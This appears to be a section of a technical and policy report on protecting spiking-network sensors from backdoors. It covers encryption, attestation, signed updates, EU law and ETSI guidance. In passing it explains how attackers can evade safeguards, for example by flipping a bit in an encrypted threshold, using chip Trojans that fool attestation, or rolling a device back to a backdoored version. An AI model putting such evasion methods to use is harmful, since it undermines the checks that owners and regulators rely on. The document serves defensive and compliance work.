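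Encryption hides a model from anyone without the key, which makes it harder to copy the weights or study them for an attack, but it doesn't necessarily prevent changes. With some common methods, flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted one. An attacker who knew where a threshold was stored could change it from 80 to 64 by flipping one bit, without learning the key. Authenticated encryption adds a check that detects such changes.

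Encryption can also hinder inspection, because most backdoor scans require access to the weights. A vendor that wants to protect its model could give an unencrypted copy to an independent laboratory. The laboratory would sign the hash of the copy it tested, and the device would compare that hash with the hash of the model it had decrypted.

### Attestation and device identity

With remote attestation, a device reports what it has loaded. The owner's server sends a random number, and the device returns it with hashes of its software, model and settings, all signed with the device's own key. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old reply. The owner can then find altered units without collecting them, which is valuable in a network of thousands of sensors. If a chip learns after delivery, the hash of its weights will change, so the report should list the fixed software and neuron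 settings separately.

Attestation depends on the hardware that produces the report. The programmable Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built leaves the stored model untouched, so the report would look correct. A dishonest chip vendor could also design the attestation circuit to produce false reports.

The device needs a key that an attacker can't copy to another device. It can store one in protected memory or derive one from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. Many such circuits use memory cells that tend to start up as 0 or 1 in a pattern particular to each chip. Suppose a chip reads 256 of these cells and 5% change between readings. Two readings of the same chip would differ in about 13 places, while readings of two different chips would differ in about 128. Error correction removes the differences between readings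 of the same chip so it can recover the same key each time, but this requires extra circuitry and computation.

Sorrentino and colleagues describe similar functions based on memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on their past voltage and current. Some neuromorphic chips use memristors to store weights, so the same kind of component could also identify the chip. But memristors' resistance drifts over time, which could make a key less reliable in a sensor that has to last for years. Sorrentino and colleagues also observe that studies of these devices often report variability without defining what an attacker knows or can do.

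A device identity helps a buyer detect counterfeit chips and sensors that someone has swapped in the field. It doesn't reveal a Trojan in a genuine chip, because that chip would still give the correct response to the identity check.

### Signed updates

An update can replace a model that passed every test, so the device should accept only signed updates. It should also keep a version counter that can't go backwards. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known backdoor.

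If a device checks only the vendor's signature, the buyer has to trust the vendor. A buyer with enough influence could ask for devices that require two signatures, one from the vendor and one that the buyer adds after running its own tests. A dishonest vendor then couldn't change the model without the buyer's approval, provided the chip enforces the rule. However, urgent repairs would take longer, and if the buyer loses its key or goes out of business, the devices may never receive another update.

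Support for these functions varies between chips, so buyers should ask for documentation of each function and test it on a sample device. One simple test is to change a single bit of a stored threshold and restart the device. If it still runs the altered model, its signature check doesn't cover the neuron settings.

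## What laws, standards and official guidance ask of suppliers

Hashes, signatures and test reports help a buyer only if suppliers provide them. EU law will soon require suppliers to provide some of this evidence, but as of December 2026, most of the requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers connected products, from routers to factory sensors. Article 15 of the AI Act deals with poisoned data and models in AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk.

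The high-risk duties in the AI Act, including Article 15, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
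| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties in the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

The two laws treat older designs differently. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to each unit, so a sensor first sold in 2028 must comply even if it was designed in 2025. Under the AI Act, a maker that lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without new duties until it significantly changes the design.

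### Component checks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* notes that this includes integrated circuits and sensors, and that the Act also applies to manufacturers outside the EU. A company that sells another firm's product under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The company whose brand is on a router like the one VulnCheck bought would therefore be responsible for firmware another company made.

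Products made exclusively for defence are exempt, so military buyers, who have the most reason to fear a targeted backdoor, must rely on national rules and their own contracts.

From December 2027, the maker of the gesture sensor will have to assess the product's security risks in writing and keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. It will also have to fix vulnerabilities during a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If the sensor is expected to last eight years, the support period should reflect that.

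The maker must also exercise "due diligence" so that components from other companies don't compromise the product. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests four ways to do this:

- check that the component's maker has shown that it complies with the Act, for example through a CE mark;
- check that the component receives regular security updates;
- look for the component in public databases of vulnerabilities;
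- carry out additional security tests.

The maker should consider one or more of these, depending on the risk. The first three would probably miss every backdoor described so far. A CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that its product complies, and a vulnerability database lists only flaws that someone has found. The Act aims to keep products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities off the market, which does little about a backdoor nobody has looked for.

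According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act applies to software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not to software they only access remotely. It would therefore cover a conversion tool such as a compiler that a chip vendor sells as a download, but generally not an online service that quantizes models. Free open-source tools are mostly exempt unless their makers earn money from them, and hosting a file on a public repository does not by itself count as selling it. The sensor maker must still exercise due diligence when it builds free software into its product.

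The Act is less clear about models. Makers must draw up a software bill of materials, which the Act defines as a record of the components in a product's software. That definition doesn't mention weights, neuron settings or training data, so a maker might list the program that loads the gesture network but not where the network came from. The European Commission can still specify what the list must contain.

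### When a maker must report a backdoor

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty also covers products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

Suppose the sensor maker confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that someone used a flashing lamp to activate a backdoor in its sensors. The maker must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a clean model on 21 December, it must send a final report by 4 January. It must also inform affected users. If it fails to report, it can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

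The duty is less clear if a laboratory finds the backdoor before anyone uses it. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a vulnerability doesn't by itself require a report if there is no evidence of malicious exploitation. But an incident can count as severe, and so require a report, if it is *capable* of harming the integrity of important functions. A break-in at the training contractor that left a backdoor in "stop" might qualify. A maker that is unsure can report voluntarily.

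The reporting deadlines start when the maker is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that a reportable event has occurred. A single misread gesture would rarely make it that certain, especially if the sensor had discarded the recording, so a maker that never looks for backdoors is unlikely to find one to report.

### Article 15 and the exception for machinery

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components used in training). Article 15 addresses the attacks in the earlier sections much more directly than the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act do, but it does not prescribe a particular test.

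A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, if its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection. The recitals (explanatory notes that create no duties of their own) add that the risk assessment for such a product should consider data poisoning. They describe the danger as attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how a system behaves. This clearly covers a hacker who alters the recordings, but a hired trainer is a harder case because it has permission to change the weights, though not to plant a backdoor.

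The gesture sensor would be high-risk only if it were a safety component and the machine containing it needed an outside conformity assessment. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* excludes components used solely for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger people. A sensor that dims the workshop lights would therefore not qualify, but one that stops a press probably would, since reading "stop" as "go" could injure someone.

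Even then, Article 15 would not apply to the sensor directly. The amendment moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Article 15 and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents.

The list leaves out Article 25, so the maker of the factory sensor will have to negotiate with suppliers without its help. The article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. It covers models, tools, services, components and processes, which should include an outside trainer, a compiler and a chip. The amendment also made breaches punishable by fines. A company that put a spiking network in a medical device could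 rely on the article from August 2028 if the device counted as high-risk.

### Standards and agency advice

The most detailed requirements are in a voluntary standard from the European standards body ETSI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It sets out 13 principles for developers, operators and those who control the data. A company must meet its "shall" provisions only if it claims to follow the standard or has agreed to in a contract. Estonia's standards body lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard (EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025)), so following it probably wouldn't be enough to show compliance with either law.

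Several of the mandatory provisions would help the sensor maker. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they supply and record where public training data came from. The second rule is sensible because, as ETSI notes, people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. Companies must also repeat evaluations on any released model they plan to use, although clean recordings alone would not reveal a backdoor. They must assess the risks when they add or change a configuration option, which could include switching from 8-bit to 4-bit weights.

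Some of the most useful measures are only recommendations. Developers *should* log changes to a model's configuration, which would include firing thresholds, and *should* use independent security testers. Operators and developers *should* monitor a model's internal states where this would help them address threats. For a spiking network, that could mean counting spikes in each layer.

techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines for secure AI development from the British and American cyber agencies, the NCSC and CISA. ETSI also refers readers to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. All of this is advice. The taxonomy is still useful in contracts because it provides standard names for attacks, including backdoor poisoning. A contract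 that forbids only "malware" would leave room for a dispute over whether altered weights count.

| | Binding in December 2026? | Training data | Model files | Conversion tools | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties only | Through the risk assessment | As part of the product | If users run them themselves | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | Yes | Yes | Not by name | Not by name |
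| AI Act, Article 25 | No | Not by name | Yes | Yes | As components |
| ETSI standard | No, unless a contract requires it | Yes | Yes | As external components | As external components |

Neither ETSI's standard nor the AI Act's new list of technology codes mentions neuromorphic hardware. The codes describe which kinds of AI an official testing body is competent to assess. A spiking gesture network would probably fall under the code for images and video, and a chip that keeps learning after delivery might fall under the code for systems that learn from their environment. A testing body could therefore have approval to assess image-recognition systems without having examined a spiking network. A buyer should ask about its experience with spiking networks before paying for an assessment.

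### What the sensor maker can put in its contracts

Nothing in the Cyber Resilience Act stops a buyer from demanding more than the legal minimum. Besides the signed provenance records described earlier, the sensor maker could ask for the following:

| Supplier | Access for testing | Help after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | The recordings and code, with permission for a second firm to repeat the training | Prompt notice of any suspected tampering; a replacement model |
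| Supplier of the conversion tool | Export of the rounded weights and thresholds | Notice before an update changes how the tool rounds |
| Chip vendor | Samples from each production run, with permission to open them | Security updates for the sensor's whole support period; notice of a change of foundry |

The notice from the trainer matters because the sensor maker's reporting deadlines start only when the maker learns of the problem. Without a clause requiring notice, a trainer that discovered a break-in might keep quiet for months. A penalty clause might not deter a front company, so the maker could also hold back part of the payment until a laboratory had tested the model.

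How much of this a small company can get from its suppliers depends on its bargaining power. A contractor competing to train its model might accept every term. A chip vendor is unlikely to change its standard contract for an order of a few thousand chips, so the company may have to choose a vendor based partly on what each one already discloses.

### Tests that these rules leave optional

None of these laws or standards specifically requires anyone to:

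- scan a spiking network's weights for a backdoor;
- test the sensor with flashing lights, altered playback speeds or other plausible triggers;
- compare a model's answers before and after quantization;
- check the firing thresholds against those used in training;
- examine the chip for added circuits.

A maker's own risk assessment could still make some of these tests necessary. A maker that concluded a backdoor in "stop" could kill someone would struggle to justify checking components only for a CE mark.

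A law that required a particular scan could become outdated as new products appear, which the Cyber Resilience Act tries to avoid by setting technology-neutral goals. Test results for the best scan for spiking networks also conflict, and a dishonest trainer could prepare for whichever scan the law named. A rule that required testing the finished device with triggers, but let the tester choose them, would avoid much of this problem.

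### Whether the paperwork is worth its cost

Supporters of documentation duties argue that buyers can't choose secure products without information about them. The Cyber Resilience Act lists this lack of information as one of two main problems, the other being widespread vulnerabilities and inconsistent updates. After an attack, records also help investigators identify which devices contain a poisoned model. A supplier that has to put its claims in writing takes a greater risk if it lies.

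The cost affects small companies most because much of it doesn't depend on sales. If documenting a sensor took ten days at €600 a day, it would add €6 per unit for a company that sold 1,000 units, but 6 cents for one that sold 100,000. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance on the Act alone is more than 80 pages long. The reporting platform adds work because companies must enter each notification in a web form, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

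EU legislators have accepted part of this criticism. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* acknowledges that delays in preparing standards and authorities made the AI Act more burdensome than expected, and it lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had also complained about the Cyber Resilience Act, welcomes changes that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance work in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*.

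Both sides' arguments leave open whether the duties would stop a backdoor, because a poisoned model can come with complete records and valid signatures. The records most useful against backdoors are hashes, threshold values and compiler versions, which are also among the cheapest because software can produce them automatically. A long written description of the development process costs more and is harder to check. A sensible rule for small suppliers would require the automatic records first and have the supplier spend the money saved on an independent test of the finished sensor.
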